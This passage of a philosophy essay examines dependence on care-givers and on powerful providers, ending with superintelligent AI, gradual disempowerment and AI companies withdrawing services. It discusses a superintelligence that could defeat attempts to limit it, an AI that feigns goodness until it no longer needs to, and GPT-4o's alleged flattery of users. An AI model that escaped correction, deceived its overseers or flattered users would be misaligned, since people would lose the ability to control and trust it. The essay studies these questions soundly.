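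Jørgensen opens with a woman who is alone and afraid of dying. She phones the municipal care office and asks for someone to come and hold her hand. The office refuses because hand-holding isn't a registered service, and she dies that night. A wheelchair would pass through Pettit's gateway because it helps a person live as an equal among other citizens. Holding the woman's hand would not have restored any ability to choose, so it is hard to see how it could pass. Jørgensen thinks Pettit's reasons for limiting public care lose their force once a theory covers a whole human life, including the years when people need the most care and the years when others need care from them.

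Pettit does consider old age and disability, and he lists many things the state owes people. The criticism is about his standard. He values care because it protects people's choices, but some people who need care have few choices left to protect. A republican could reply that the state's duties have to end somewhere, and that friends or volunteers should hold people's hands. That is little help to the woman who rang, because she has no friends.

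The case also shows that accountability does not guarantee care. The office may have followed a published list that elected councillors had approved, and she could perhaps have appealed against the decision if she had lived. She went without what she needed even though nobody in that office held arbitrary power over her in Lovett's sense.

### What excuses parental power

Because a small child can't yet run her own life, parents can overrule her without wronging her. People also tend to accept parents' power because it ends at an age the parents don't choose, because good parents use it to prepare the child to manage without them, and because teachers, relatives, doctors and courts can step in. These reasons don't carry equal weight.

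Suppose a man's neighbour takes away his bank cards for a year, under a retired judge's supervision, to teach him thrift and make him more independent. The neighbour wrongs him, because he can already manage his money and never agreed to the arrangement. A time limit, a good aim and outside oversight make a guardian's power safer, but it is the other person's incapacity that permits her to have it.

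Some adults lack capacity, though seldom for everything. A woman with dementia may be unable to handle a bank account but able to choose her lunch. Following Joan Tronto, Jesenková (2025) says in *The Relationship of Care and Power* that being dependent in one part of life doesn't make a person dependent in all of it, and that people go on judging their own needs while others look after them. A guardian who controls the woman's money therefore needs a separate reason to control her visitors.

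The time limit doesn't apply to Kittay's daughter Sesha, who will never outgrow her need for care. Tronto holds that one of the main aims of care is to end dependence or keep it to a minimum. If Sesha's care were judged by whether it ended her dependence, it would have failed, yet by Kittay's account it has given her a good life. A weaker version of the aim does fit her case, that carers shouldn't make anyone more dependent than she has to be. Because no time limit protects Sesha, she needs outside oversight more than an ordinary child does.

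Oversight carries over best to competent adults, though in a different form. Someone else has to check on a baby's behalf, but an adult can complain, take the provider to court, vote it out or hire another. She can also agree to help or refuse it, so nobody else needs to judge what is good for her first. Her consent and the provider's accountability justify the care, as incapacity does for an infant.

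### Colonial rule as care

Colonial governments justified ruling competent adults by comparing them to children. John Stuart Mill, who worked for the East India Company for most of his career, wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that his principle of liberty did not apply to children. He also excluded "backward" societies, as if whole peoples were under age, and held that a despot could legitimately rule them if he aimed at their improvement.

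Sixty years later the Covenant of the League of Nations turned this idea into law for territories that Germany and the Ottoman Empire lost in the First World War. It described the inhabitants as "not yet able to stand by themselves" and placed them under the tutelage of "advanced nations". The mandate system included three of the justifications for parental power: an alleged incapacity, the goal of development, and annual reports to a commission in Geneva. But it set no date for tutelage to end. Britain ended its mandate over Iraq in 1932, while South Africa kept South West Africa, now Namibia, until 1990, more than forty years after the League dissolved.

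Uma Narayan (1995), in *Colonialism and Its Others*, argued that colonial rulers had justified themselves in terms that resemble those of care ethics. They portrayed colonised people as childlike and their own rule as a burden they bore for those people's good, leaving out the labour and raw materials the colonies supplied to them. Narayan's lesson is that care ethicists need to do more than point out that people are connected and depend on each other, since colonial officials could have agreed with that. Care ethicists also need to ask who is describing the relationship and whom the description serves.

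Some care ethicists had already seen this danger. Jesenková reports two of Tronto's warnings: that carers may come to think they know people's needs better than those people do, and that the powerful define others' needs partly to preserve their own position. Tronto's remedy is democratic care, in which everyone involved helps decide what people need and who will provide it. Sara Ruddick, who models care on a mother raising a child, distinguishes good maternal practice from a degenerate form marked by rigid and excessive control.

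Jesenková thinks equal power is desirable but not enough to prevent abuse, and that carers and institutions must also be responsive to the people they look after. This is true of a hospital ward, but responsiveness alone does not answer Narayan, because a governor can listen carefully to petitions and still decide by himself which to grant. Tronto's demand that the people cared for share in the decision does answer Narayan, and it brings care ethics close to Pettit's view.

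Kittay can reply that much of what colonial rulers provided wasn't care, because it didn't meet her uptake requirement, and that their rule was domination by her definition, because they used their power to enrich themselves at their subjects' expense. That is the right verdict on the empires that existed, but it leaves open what she should say about an imaginary governor who builds hospitals, takes nothing for himself and can't be removed. She could say that ruling competent adults without their consent is against their interests, however well he does it, because they have an interest in governing themselves. I think this is the natural reading of her view, but it means that, where adults are concerned, she and Pettit would agree about the governor and differ mainly over a provider who gives people what they need and never tells them what to do.

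### Hinton's proposal for maternal AI

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has proposed a version of the parental model for machines. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said people would not be able to keep AI systems submissive once the systems were much more intelligent than people. He suggested giving them something like maternal instincts, so that they would care about people even after becoming more powerful. The only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He admitted he didn't know how to build such an instinct.

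The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed with this framing at the same conference and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, who had briefly run OpenAI, preferred building collaborative relationships between people and AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was more sympathetic. He said he had long argued for building drives into AI systems and named empathy and submission to humans as the two most important, although Hinton expected submission to fail.

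A baby has only limited control over its mother. It can get her out of bed by crying, but it has no say in where the family lives or who else may hold it. Even the crying works only because she cares, so in Pettit's terms the baby has latitude that lasts as long as her good will does.

The excuses for parental power also fit a superintelligent system badly. It would be cleverer than any adult, but a parent's power isn't justified merely by the child being less clever. If it were, a brilliant woman could take charge of her neighbours' lives. A parent's guardianship ends when the child grows up, but people might never catch up with such a system, so its guardianship would have no natural end. Human parents also live among other adults of similar ability who can notice when something is wrong. Gheaus's godparents would have no obvious counterpart unless there were several independent systems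 able to check one another.

On Jesenková's reading, Ruddick thinks a good mother learns humility because she can't protect her child from everything, and that a carer who tries to control every danger comes to dominate the child. Human mothers learn this humility partly by failing. An AI system powerful enough to remove nearly every danger would have less occasion to learn it, and its concern for people's safety might lead it to forbid risky activities such as mountain climbing.

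Hinton was mainly talking about survival, so none of this refutes him. If people can't control such systems, they would be far better off with ones that care about them than with ones that don't. The maternal instinct could also include a wish for people to run their own lives, as good mothers want their grown children to do. The system might then step back whenever people asked it to, and on Kittay's definition it would dominate nobody. Pettit would ask what happened if it stopped wanting to step back. Unless people could still correct it or switch it off, the system would decide.

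## Whether being only a recipient is a harm of its own

A provider can be fully accountable to the people it supplies and still need nothing from them. The rich woman who feeds a town still doesn't need the townspeople's work, business or company after her contract makes her accountable to them.

The townspeople might still object that life goes worse for a person nobody needs. They might also say that they would be safer if she needed them, because they could then withhold something if she treated them badly. The first objection, unlike the second, doesn't depend on how she might treat them.

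### The need to be needed

The philosopher Kimberley Brownlee thinks people need to give support as well as receive it. *Being Sure of Each Other* (Cornelissen, 2021) is a discussion of Brownlee's book of the same name, where she says that we are people "who need to be needed". When Piglet, lost in the woods, turns to Winnie-the-Pooh for comfort, he gives Pooh the chance to matter to someone.

Brownlee concludes that people have a right to the means of trying to sustain others, though not a right to a friend or to somebody to look after. In *The Lonely Heart Breaks* (2016) she calls violations of this right social contribution injustice. This can involve wrongly assuming that a person has little to contribute, as when people treat fathers as less valuable to a family than mothers, or disrupting a person's chances to contribute. Her example of disruption is an older person who gets a different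 carer every week, and so can never ask how the carer's daughter is or show that she can be trusted. She could lack these chances even if the washing and cooking were excellent and the council that arranges them answered every complaint she made about them.

The political theorist Martin O'Neill, who took part in the discussion, found much of this convincing but thought it asked too much of other people. He discussed Brownlee's example of Captain Boycott, a land agent in County Mayo whom the villagers shunned in 1880. Brownlee thinks they breached his social rights, even if they were justified overall. O'Neill sides with the villagers because he thinks they only used their freedom to choose their company. But the shunning could have made Boycott's life worse even if it violated no right, so O'Neill's objection about rights doesn't refute Brownlee's claim about harm.

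Defenders of contributive justice make a similar claim about work, that justice concerns what people get to do for others as well as what they receive. In *How to Make Opportunity Equal* (2007), Paul Gomberg argues that everyone should share the routine work so that everyone also gets a chance to do complex work and earn esteem for it. *Good Work* suggests how contributing can make a job good for the person who does it. Most jobs consist of tasks that have to be done, so a hospital cleaner has little say over what she cleans, but she can still be glad to do it if she cares about the patients.

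On this view, the value of a hospital cleaner's work depends partly on the patients' need for it. If a machine has already cleaned the ward perfectly, mopping it again helps nobody, and paying her wouldn't change that. A provider who met every need would therefore take something from people who would like to meet those needs themselves. But there are some needs that only a particular person can meet. A boy wants his grandmother at the school play, and free food and housing don't make her easier to replace.

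Suppose two widows in the town get all their food from the rich woman. One looks after her grandchildren every afternoon, and the other has nobody who wants her help. They depend on the rich woman equally, but only the second has Brownlee's complaint. So the complaint must be about having nobody to give to, rather than about dependence on the provider as such. A man who grows all his own food can have the same complaint.

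People also give and receive at different times. MacIntyre, who counts receiving well among the virtues of acknowledged dependence, described networks of giving and receiving that extend over whole lives. People receive care from parents and teachers, and later give it to others who may never have done anything for them. On this account, an infant doesn't have to be useful yet, and a dying man may have been useful for sixty years. The account is less helpful for someone who will never be able to do much for others.

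### What Kittay's daughter gives back

*Citizenship, Ability and Contribution* (DeVidi et al.) quotes Rawls's statement that the first problem of justice concerns "full and active participants in society". Passages collected in the University of Waterloo's *Kittay's critique of Rawls* show that Rawls counted raising children as socially necessary labour and wanted health care to help sick people return to work. But he set aside people whose disabilities are so grave that they can never be "normal contributing members of social cooperation". He thought we obviously have duties to them, but left open whether his theory could be extended to cover them or might have to be rejected.

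If a person's claim to support rests on what she contributes, Kittay's daughter Sesha seems to have no claim. Kittay replies that Sesha does give something back, in affection rather than labour. Kittay also denies that the person who receives care must repay it herself. Under doulia, the return comes from other people, in a chain that Kittay extends to future generations.

Sesha's affection is a good answer to anyone who says she only receives. The people who love her want her company, and nobody else can provide it. But affection would be a poor basis for her right to care. If the right depended on affection, a man whose dementia had made him hostile to everyone would lose it, and people who could still be charming would have the reason Rousseau gave to flatter their helpers.

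Repayment by a third party avoids this, because it requires nothing from the man. However, it only gives his carer a return and doesn't make him a contributor, so it can't answer Brownlee's complaint. He may not have that complaint. If contributing is good for people because they want to be of use, someone who has lost any idea of being useful doesn't miss out by not contributing. The complaint is strongest for people who could help others and know that nobody wants them to, including many disabled people whom others wrongly assume to have nothing to offer.

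### Evidence on giving and receiving help

If people need to contribute, those who mostly receive should do worse than those who also give. The psychologist Stephanie Brown and colleagues tested this in *Providing social support may be more beneficial than receiving it* (2003). They asked both partners in 423 older married couples in the Detroit area what support they gave and received, and recorded who died over the next five years. People who gave practical help to friends, relatives and neighbours were less likely to die, as were people who gave emotional support to their spouse. Receiving support had no effect on mortality once the researchers took giving into account.

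Chen, Lam and colleagues (2021), in *The balance of giving versus receiving social support and all-cause mortality*, followed 6,325 American adults for 23 years, and about a fifth of them died in that time. At the start, participants reported how many hours a month they spent giving and receiving unpaid practical help such as lifts and childcare. The median was seven hours given and none received. The researchers divided participants into three groups by the difference between hours given and hours received, and adjusted for age, education, heart disease, cancer and several other factors.

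People who received more help than they gave had a death rate 28% higher than those who gave modestly more than they received. The rate was also 19% higher among people who gave over nine hours a month more than they received. When the researchers looked at giving alone, people who gave less than two hours a month had a death rate 22% higher than those who gave between two and 15. Hours of help received, taken alone, had no detectable link with mortality. This counts against the idea that receiving help harms people, and fits Brownlee's idea that they suffer from having too little chance to give it.

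This is weak support, though, because people in good health can more easily help others, for example by driving a neighbour to hospital. Chen and colleagues found little sign that people with a diagnosed chronic illness gave less, but a person can be frail without a diagnosis. They also left out help between spouses, so a man whose wife dressed him every morning could count as receiving nothing. The results for emotional support were weaker and not statistically significant overall.

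A Taiwanese study of 2,669 people aged 67 and over, *Association of providing/receiving support on the mortality of older adults*, adjusted for several measures of health. Among those who lived with their families, people who provided support had an 11% lower death rate. The difference is modest, and the same doubt about health applies to it.

Randomised trials deal with that doubt better, though they measure loneliness and mood, not survival. *The effects of volunteering on loneliness among lonely older adults* (2025) describes one in Hong Kong. The trial assigned 375 people aged 50 to 70 either to volunteering or to lessons about mental health (Jiang, Yeung and colleagues, *Prosocial Engagement Reduces Loneliness Among Older Adults*, 2025). The volunteers learned to give telephone support to lonely older people who lived alone in poverty. Volunteering reduced the volunteers' own loneliness,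 but it also gave them somebody to talk to regularly, so the company may have helped them more than feeling useful did.

*Longitudinal associations between formal volunteering and well-being among retired older people* reports a trial in which retired people who took up volunteering had better psychosocial health over 12 months than controls who did not volunteer. This is weaker evidence than a comparison of the complete groups, because it leaves out any controls who chose to volunteer, and they may have differed from the rest.

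*Experimental paradigm to test the effects of providing social support* (Hajak, Grimm and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that helping benefits the helper under some conditions and harms them under others. In one set of experiments, people who could choose how much money to give felt better afterwards, and people who had no choice did not. Helpers also seem to benefit more when they can see that their help works. People who look after ill relatives often become depressed, but those who feel they chose the role report less stress and strain.

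A provider that met everyone's basic needs could therefore make helping better in one way and worse in another. A daughter would no longer have to nurse her father herself, so whatever she did for him would be her own choice. But if the provider nursed him better than she could, she would have less reason to think her help made a difference.

### Whether mutual need protects people

The complaint about safety starts from the fact that a person whom others need has something to withhold. In Gheaus's example of a separated couple, Ada needs Bob's income and Bob needs Ada's goodwill to stay close to their children, so each has a hold over the other. Pettit used "antipower" to mean the ability to resist or control someone else's power to interfere. If the two holds are equally strong, one could say that they cancel out and neither parent dominates the other.

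Gheaus doubts this, because an income and a bond with one's children are so important that nobody can fully compensate a person for losing one, certainly not by letting him take the other from someone else. Each person knows that the other might retaliate out of spite, so each will at times find it hard to look the other in the eye. She suggests that they may dominate each other equally but not symmetrically, because each threatens a different interest.

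It doesn't follow that mutual domination is twice as bad as one-way domination. Suppose the children grow up and make up their own minds about their father. Ada loses her power over Bob but still needs his money. There is now less domination, but Ada is worse off, because Bob can take an easier job at half the pay without worrying about her response. Her power over him had given her some protection, even though it was objectionable in itself and might have failed if he had been angry enough.

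A better arrangement would make that protection unnecessary. Gheaus considers a basic income, which would reduce Ada's need for Bob's earnings, although she warns that it might encourage women to leave paid work. On her analysis, parents also have a reason to share their children's daily care, so that neither depends on the other for the children's trust. If spouses can support themselves and have time for their own relationships with their children, she thinks antipower may be all one should hope for in their remaining dependencies.

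### When institutions no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) apply the idea of lost protection to whole societies. They describe a slower process than those in most discussion of AI risk, one that requires neither people misusing AI nor systems suddenly seizing control. Their central claim, as Kulveit summarises it in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, is that economies, states and cultures have served human interests mostly because they needed people.

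Firms have needed workers, so they have had to pay wages. Governments have needed taxes, soldiers and officials, and enough consent to avoid strikes and revolts. A culture that left people unable to work or raise children would have struggled to survive. If AI systems can do nearly all the work, these needs can weaken without anyone intending it. A firm that keeps its human staff may lose out to rivals that replace theirs. A government can fund itself by taxing AI companies, and it no longer depends on soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. People who have lost their wages then have less influence over the laws that could have protected them.

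Such people would have less to bargain with than Smith's Highland tenants, whose landowner needed them in war. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) accepts the argument and compares the result to rentier states, which earn most of their income from a resource such as oil and so have less reason to look after their citizens. The comparison shows that the danger is real but not that the outcome is inevitable. Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy, but it was one before it found oil and still needs its people's work and taxes.

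*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* agrees that states would lose an incentive to serve their citizens, but doubts that everyone would lose power. People would still own capital even if they earned no wages, so the income from AI would go to human owners, who could influence culture through what they chose to buy. If developers had made AI systems do what people want, the heads of the leading states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers. The paper questions why these few dozen people would compete so fiercely that they lost control themselves. On this view, a few people would probably end up with nearly all the power. The paper's guess is that everyone losing power, even though AI systems do what people want, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

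The same critic argues that people could deal with a gradual problem as it developed, and that handing decisions to well-aligned AI might benefit them. In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one of its authors told a critic that serious disempowerment could occur even if the critic's listed assumptions did not fully hold. The author also thought that gradual disempowerment would make an AI takeover more likely.

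This dispute makes little difference to an ordinary recipient. If she owns nothing and nobody wants her labour, her position is much the same whether fifty people hold the power or nobody does. Owning shares in the AI companies would help, because she would then be an owner as well as a recipient. But her shares are worth something only while courts enforce her rights, and the argument gives a reason to worry that governments might not keep the courts working for her.

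*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios bring in society and politics but say too little about how they work. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes that institutions come to treat human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they delegate more decisions to AI. People then get less practice at making those decisions, until they can no longer challenge the results. This is plausible, given the evidence that people who let a tool think for them do worse without it soon afterwards. But those experiments lasted minutes, and a parliament that noticed the problem could keep some decisions for itself.

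*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered if they have lost any real say over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic way of getting it back, even if they remain numerous and prosperous. The paper notes that dependence doesn't necessarily lead to this. A population that lived entirely on the output of AI systems would not be disempowered if it could still change who ran them and on what terms.

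### Under a perfectly accountable provider

The complaint about safety wouldn't apply to a perfectly accountable provider. If votes and courts can reliably make the rich woman keep supplying the town, the townspeople don't also need her to want their labour. But strikes and unpaid taxes have helped keep votes and courts effective, and if people had no labour or taxes to withhold, an official who ignored a ruling might have less to fear. This gives us reason to doubt that a provider who needs nobody would stay accountable, though it isn't an objection to one who did.

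The complaint about usefulness could still hold against one-way dependence wherever the provider's help left people with too little worth doing for each other. Suppose the town's baker has to close her shop because the rich woman gives away better bread. The baker votes for the board, eats well and doesn't fear losing her supply, but she misses making something her neighbours needed. The board could tell the rich woman to stop baking. People would then come back to the baker's shop, but she would know they needed her bread only because they had voted to give up something better.

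## Dependence on whoever controls advanced AI

People who distrust the rich woman can at least take her to court. If their provider were a machine far more intelligent than any judge, their options would be less clear. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, warned in 1970 that once computers took control, people might never get it back, and that with luck the machines might "decide to keep us as pets".

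Many researchers have tried to work out how to make advanced AI friendly, so that it would continue to care about human interests. Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that people would be unfree even if this succeeded, because they would still be in the AI's power, as a pet is in the power of even a kind owner.

### Sparrow on friendly machines

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Sparrow's argument as follows. People should want to be free, so they should not want anything to dominate them. A friendly superintelligence would dominate them, because it could interfere arbitrarily in their choices. Therefore, they should not want one to exist.

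Few people reject the first premise. The second follows from Pettit's idea of freedom, under which a person with even a kind master is not free. Sparrow mostly defends the claim that a friendly machine would still dominate people. One might object that the machine would interfere only for their good. He replies that a benevolent dictator does the same, and that people under such power are free only if they could resist it.

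Sparrow holds that power has to be "hostage to reason". A government must justify itself to its citizens, and they must be able to stop it when they aren't convinced, in the last resort by overthrowing it. He sees some merit in having the machine ask people what they want and then carry it out, as a civil service does for a government. But writers on superintelligence usually assume that such a machine could defeat any attempt to limit its power. If so, people could not make it consult them, even if it always chose to.

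Sparrow argues that even a machine built never to want to harm anyone would leave people unfree, because it could still harm them if it wanted to. To be free, people would need a machine that was unable to act against their interests, and he doubts that anyone could build one. He also questions whether something with such fixed desires would be an agent, and warns that its fixed idea of people's interests might come to differ from their own.

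This is the weakest of Sparrow's answers. A slave with a kind master has reason to please him because his mood might change, but if a machine's disposition could never change, people would gain nothing by pleasing it. Sparrow admits that the case pushes republican intuitions to their limits. But in practice, people could hardly be certain they had such a machine. He expects them to pander to a superintelligence as dogs and cats work to please their owners.

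The argument also depends on nobody being able to stop the machine. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales points out that people wouldn't necessarily lose power if AI systems gained vast power, and that writers on the subject have neglected the step from one to the other. A machine that ran every mine in the asteroid belt would be very powerful, but it wouldn't dominate people on Earth who could do without the metal. Whether a real system would be in the position Sparrow describes depends on what it was connected to and who could disconnect it.

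Sparrow concludes that anyone who thinks AI research might produce a superintelligence should reconsider doing that research at all. But he allows that in some circumstances people should agree to become AI's pets. He therefore treats domination as something very bad that other considerations might outweigh.

### Luck's comparison with God

Luck explains why it matters whether life as a pet would be bad. If the best possible outcome of a flight were a hijacking that everyone survived, people could refuse to board without knowing the odds of a crash. Similarly, if life as a pet were the best that advanced AI could offer, and that life would be bad, people could reject the technology without knowing the odds of something worse. Some people are happy with the prospect of living as pets. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, said that people would want to be the family pet and have someone look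 after them.

Luck thinks Sparrow's reasoning proves too much, because it implies that people should also want God not to exist. The philosopher Richard Swinburne conceives of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good. People couldn't overthrow such a being, meet it as an equal or control whether it interfered with them. Anyone who rejects the conclusion about God, including an atheist who would like there to be a God, has to give up one of Sparrow's premises.

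The comparison also weakens Sparrow's point about fixed desires. A perfectly good God can't want to do wrong, and most people can't want to torture a child for fun, but we don't usually conclude that they aren't agents.

Luck gives up the premise that people should want to be as free as possible. In one imagined future, humanity has a friendly superintelligence that can't act against human interests. People become decadent and fearful, and they destroy or dominate all other intelligent life to protect their luxuries. In another, the machine can act against human interests and stops people before they begin. The second future is better, although the machine dominates humanity in it. Luck concludes that people should want to be "optimally free", which means having as much freedom as they can while something remains able to interfere when interference is right. It would interfere sparingly,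 ignoring a parent who scolded a child a little too harshly but stopping one who burned a child with a cigarette.

The story shows that other things matter besides human freedom, but not that people need a master with power over everything they do. A machine that could disable warships but had no access to schools or marriages would also save the aliens, and it would dominate people much less. Luck could answer that anything able to stop a whole advanced species could probably do much else. That may be true, but then the wider power is a regrettable side effect of the protection.

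Luck also cites Gheaus's view of parents as evidence that domination is sometimes permissible, without claiming that adults are like children. But Gheaus's reasons concern care and intimacy, and they don't easily apply to the relationship between competent adults and a machine.

Philosophers of religion disagree about a similar comparison. Nicholas Hadsell argues that God has authority over people because he is their parent, and parents need authority to carry out their duties. Swan (2026) objects in *How does God relate to mature rational agents?* that parenthood is the wrong model for God's relation to mature rational creatures. If Swan is right, parenthood is hardly a better model for our relation to AI, since God is supposed to have made us, whereas we made AI.

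Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024) reply directly to Luck in *There is no "AI" in "Freedom" or in "God"*. They find it highly problematic to accept such a dominator if people understand how it works, and even more so if they don't. The second claim is persuasive because people would have to judge a machine by its behaviour, whereas God is good by definition on Swinburne's account. A machine that was only pretending to be good would behave well until it no longer needed to. Luck isn't confident that a superintelligence would be the right kind of dominator, so the disagreement with Sparrow about what people should build may be small.

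Someone who wants a superintelligence to exist has a reason to build one, unlike someone who wants God to exist, who doesn't have to do anything about it. Whoever builds a superintelligence will also try to decide whom it serves.

### The system and its controller

Sparrow and Luck both discuss a machine with a will of its own, but the AI systems people use today belong to companies, whose managers decide what the systems do, what they cost and who may use them. Sparrow comes close to this subject when he suggests that researchers have paid so little attention to domination because many of them get their funding from organisations that already have vast power over the people who use their products.

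*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) discusses an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that government by algorithm could reduce domination. In their view, algorithms can't dominate anyone because they have no will, and using them leaves less to the moods and discretion of officials. But Sparks and Jayaram make an exception for an algorithm that would "simply transmit the will of its creators". If a bank uses one to decide who gets a loan, its customers need some way to challenge the bank.

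Hamilton finds that people have hardly any such power over social media companies, whose algorithms can influence what they buy and think. States struggle to give people this power because the companies operate across borders and change their products faster than legislators can respond.

Suppose an AI system allocates flats in a city, and one director of the company that owns it can change the rules. Rousseau thought that dependence on things, unlike dependence on people, did no harm to liberty. On his view, relying on a system that nobody could alter would be like relying on a river, but relying on this one means depending on the director, however many machines stand between her and the tenants. She could easily use the system to conceal her role. In Rousseau's *Emile*, the pupil mistakes his tutor's decisions for facts of nature, and a family that doesn't get a larger flat might similarly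 mistake the director's policy for a fact about the software.

Making the system unalterable wouldn't necessarily help. If its designers forgot that some people use wheelchairs, those people would be stuck with unsuitable flats, and nobody could correct the mistake. They would have no master, but they would be worse off than tenants whose director responded to complaints.

The distinction matters for Kolodny too. On his account, only individual people can subordinate anyone, so the director can rank above the tenants, but neither the system nor the company can. Pettit thinks collective and artificial agents can also dominate people. He counts a system as an agent if it can reliably pursue a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of them. An advanced AI system could fit that description whether or not it was conscious. But he also holds that an agent can dominate someone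 only if it is aware of its power. It may be hard to tell whether a machine has that awareness, but the director presumably knows that she can change the rules.

These two kinds of dependence call for different safeguards, and a safeguard against one may make the other worse. Engineers could address Sparrow's worry by building a system that always obeyed the director. But human clerks in a housing office can refuse an outrageous order or tell a newspaper about it, and tenants would lose that protection if obedient machines replaced all the clerks.

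### A generous AI controller

Suppose that one company supplies nearly everyone's food, housing and medicine. Its director is kind and the deliveries never fail, but the public has no say in what she does next.

Someone who thinks dependence is harmful in itself would object to relying on the director even if voters could dismiss her. If her system failed, everyone would be affected, and in time hardly anyone would know how to farm without it. Some people would also miss work they were good at, and the more the director did for them, the less they would have to do. But she could supply flour and let people bake, so even the objection about lost work is partly about how she helps.

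Kittay would ask whether people could take up what they received, and whether anyone noticed when they couldn't. She wouldn't say that the director dominated them, since the director never uses her power against their interests. Kittay's idea of nested dependencies doesn't quite fit this case, because human carers need support of their own, while machines don't need rest. If machines did all the caring, the people who do it now would be spared its burdens but would also lose the ties that come with it.

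In *Who gets to define care in the age of AI?*, Green (2026) denies that machines could take over care in this way. She thinks care is a relationship, and AI systems do not feel or relate to people in the human sense. She fears that once people accept that technology can care, they will expect less of care and treat human company as optional. Because people had stopped asking for more, the director might then believe that she had met their need.

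Writers on disability rights would ask who chooses the help. If the director sends every household a well-planned box of food, she treats them rather like residents who have to eat supper at five. She could instead give each person a budget to spend on whatever the systems can make. The American trials of cash allowances suggest this would be much better, but people would control their help only as long as she let them.

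Republicans object to this, as they did with the rich woman. Their objection would mostly disappear if people could enforce their claims in court, contest the director's decisions and remove her.

### Services that companies have withdrawn

No company supplies nearly everything people need, but technology companies have already withdrawn services that people relied on. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed older models from its chatbot, ChatGPT. One of these was GPT-4o, which some people had built their work around and others regarded as a friend. Users had no warning and no formal way to appeal, so they protested in public. Within about a day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that paying subscribers would be able to use GPT-4o again.

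On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but given ChatGPT's size, that is hundreds of thousands of people. Many of them protested again, and this time OpenAI went ahead.

OpenAI had reasons to withdraw GPT-4o. The model tended to flatter people, and lawsuits filed in November 2025 alleged that it had encouraged delusions and suicide. If users had been able to veto the withdrawal, they might have kept a product that was harming some of them. But they had no part in weighing those reasons. OpenAI decided to give them what they wanted in August, then decided against it in February.

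In June 2025, the AI company Anthropic cut off most direct access to its Claude models for Windsurf, a start-up with a popular coding tool. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said he had received less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for his company to be selling Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf bought some capacity from other suppliers and offered its customers a discount on a rival model from Google.

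The programmers who used Windsurf had not caused the dispute with Anthropic and had no say in it, but they had other models to use, which limited the damage. A second shop nearby protects a household in the same way when one grocer refuses to serve it. People who wanted GPT-4o for company could also use another chatbot, but many felt that no other could replace it.

The following month, Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara. The company sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that it had paid for the services, and Microsoft restored them within days. It is unclear how much the lawsuit influenced this decision, but Nayara had lawyers, a commercial contract and access to a court in a country where Microsoft does a lot of business. GPT-4o's users had accepted terms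 that allowed OpenAI to change or discontinue its service.

The Nayara case also shows that others besides the provider may have power over the people who need it. Microsoft was responding to a decision by European governments, which Indians can't vote out. An Indian who relied on an American AI company might therefore depend on its managers, on the American government and on any other government the company felt it had to obey.

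### Who can overrule the people in charge

Whether anyone can overrule the leaders of an AI company depends partly on its shares and its charter. In its annual report filed in early 2026, Meta told investors that Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes and can therefore decide who sits on the board. The directors can advise or criticise him, but they can't remove him for long, because he can replace them.

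When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, it gave a non-profit foundation the power to appoint and replace the company's directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. This check is weaker than it looks on paper, because almost the same people sat on both boards, including Sam Altman, the chief executive.

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had voted to remove him then left the board. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but it couldn't keep the company running without people who wanted him back.

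Shareholders, directors and employees are also different people from those who rely on the service. A company can be strictly accountable to its investors without being accountable to any of the people it supplies. If investors think a poor district costs too much to serve, their control over the director makes things worse for its residents.

### What would make a controller accountable

People would be more secure if they had enforceable claims to what they need. The law could entitle every household to supplies from the director, as it entitles Coffee's pensioner to an income. But judges would have reason to worry about ruling against the director if her systems also kept the court's records and paid its staff. To enforce these claims, the courts would need to be able to work without her.

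Rival providers would help by letting people leave. This is practical only if people can take their records and contacts with them, and Utah has passed a law requiring social media companies to allow this. Rivals offer less protection if they all rent computers from the same supplier. They also can't replace something that only one company makes, as users of GPT-4o found.

People who stay need to be able to contest decisions, not just hear about them in advance. OpenAI told users two weeks ahead that it would retire GPT-4o, but it gave them nobody independent to appeal to. An effective appeal would go to someone who could demand the company's reasons, delay the decision and reverse it. The delay would have to be long enough for people to arrange something else. Two weeks may be enough to switch chatbots, but a district about to lose its only source of food might need years to start farming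 again.

The public might also have the power to remove the controller, but this would do little good if her successor inherited the same unchecked powers, or if nobody else knew how to run the systems. OpenAI's board faced a similar problem in 2023, when it had the power to dismiss Sam Altman but depended on the staff who supported him. To make its power of removal effective, the public would have to prepare a replacement in advance.

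How much people need each of these protections depends on which others they have. They could manage with few rights against any one provider if they had ten independent ones to choose from, but if there were only one, they couldn't leave, and their protection would depend entirely on courts, appeals and the power to remove the controller.

### Civic AI

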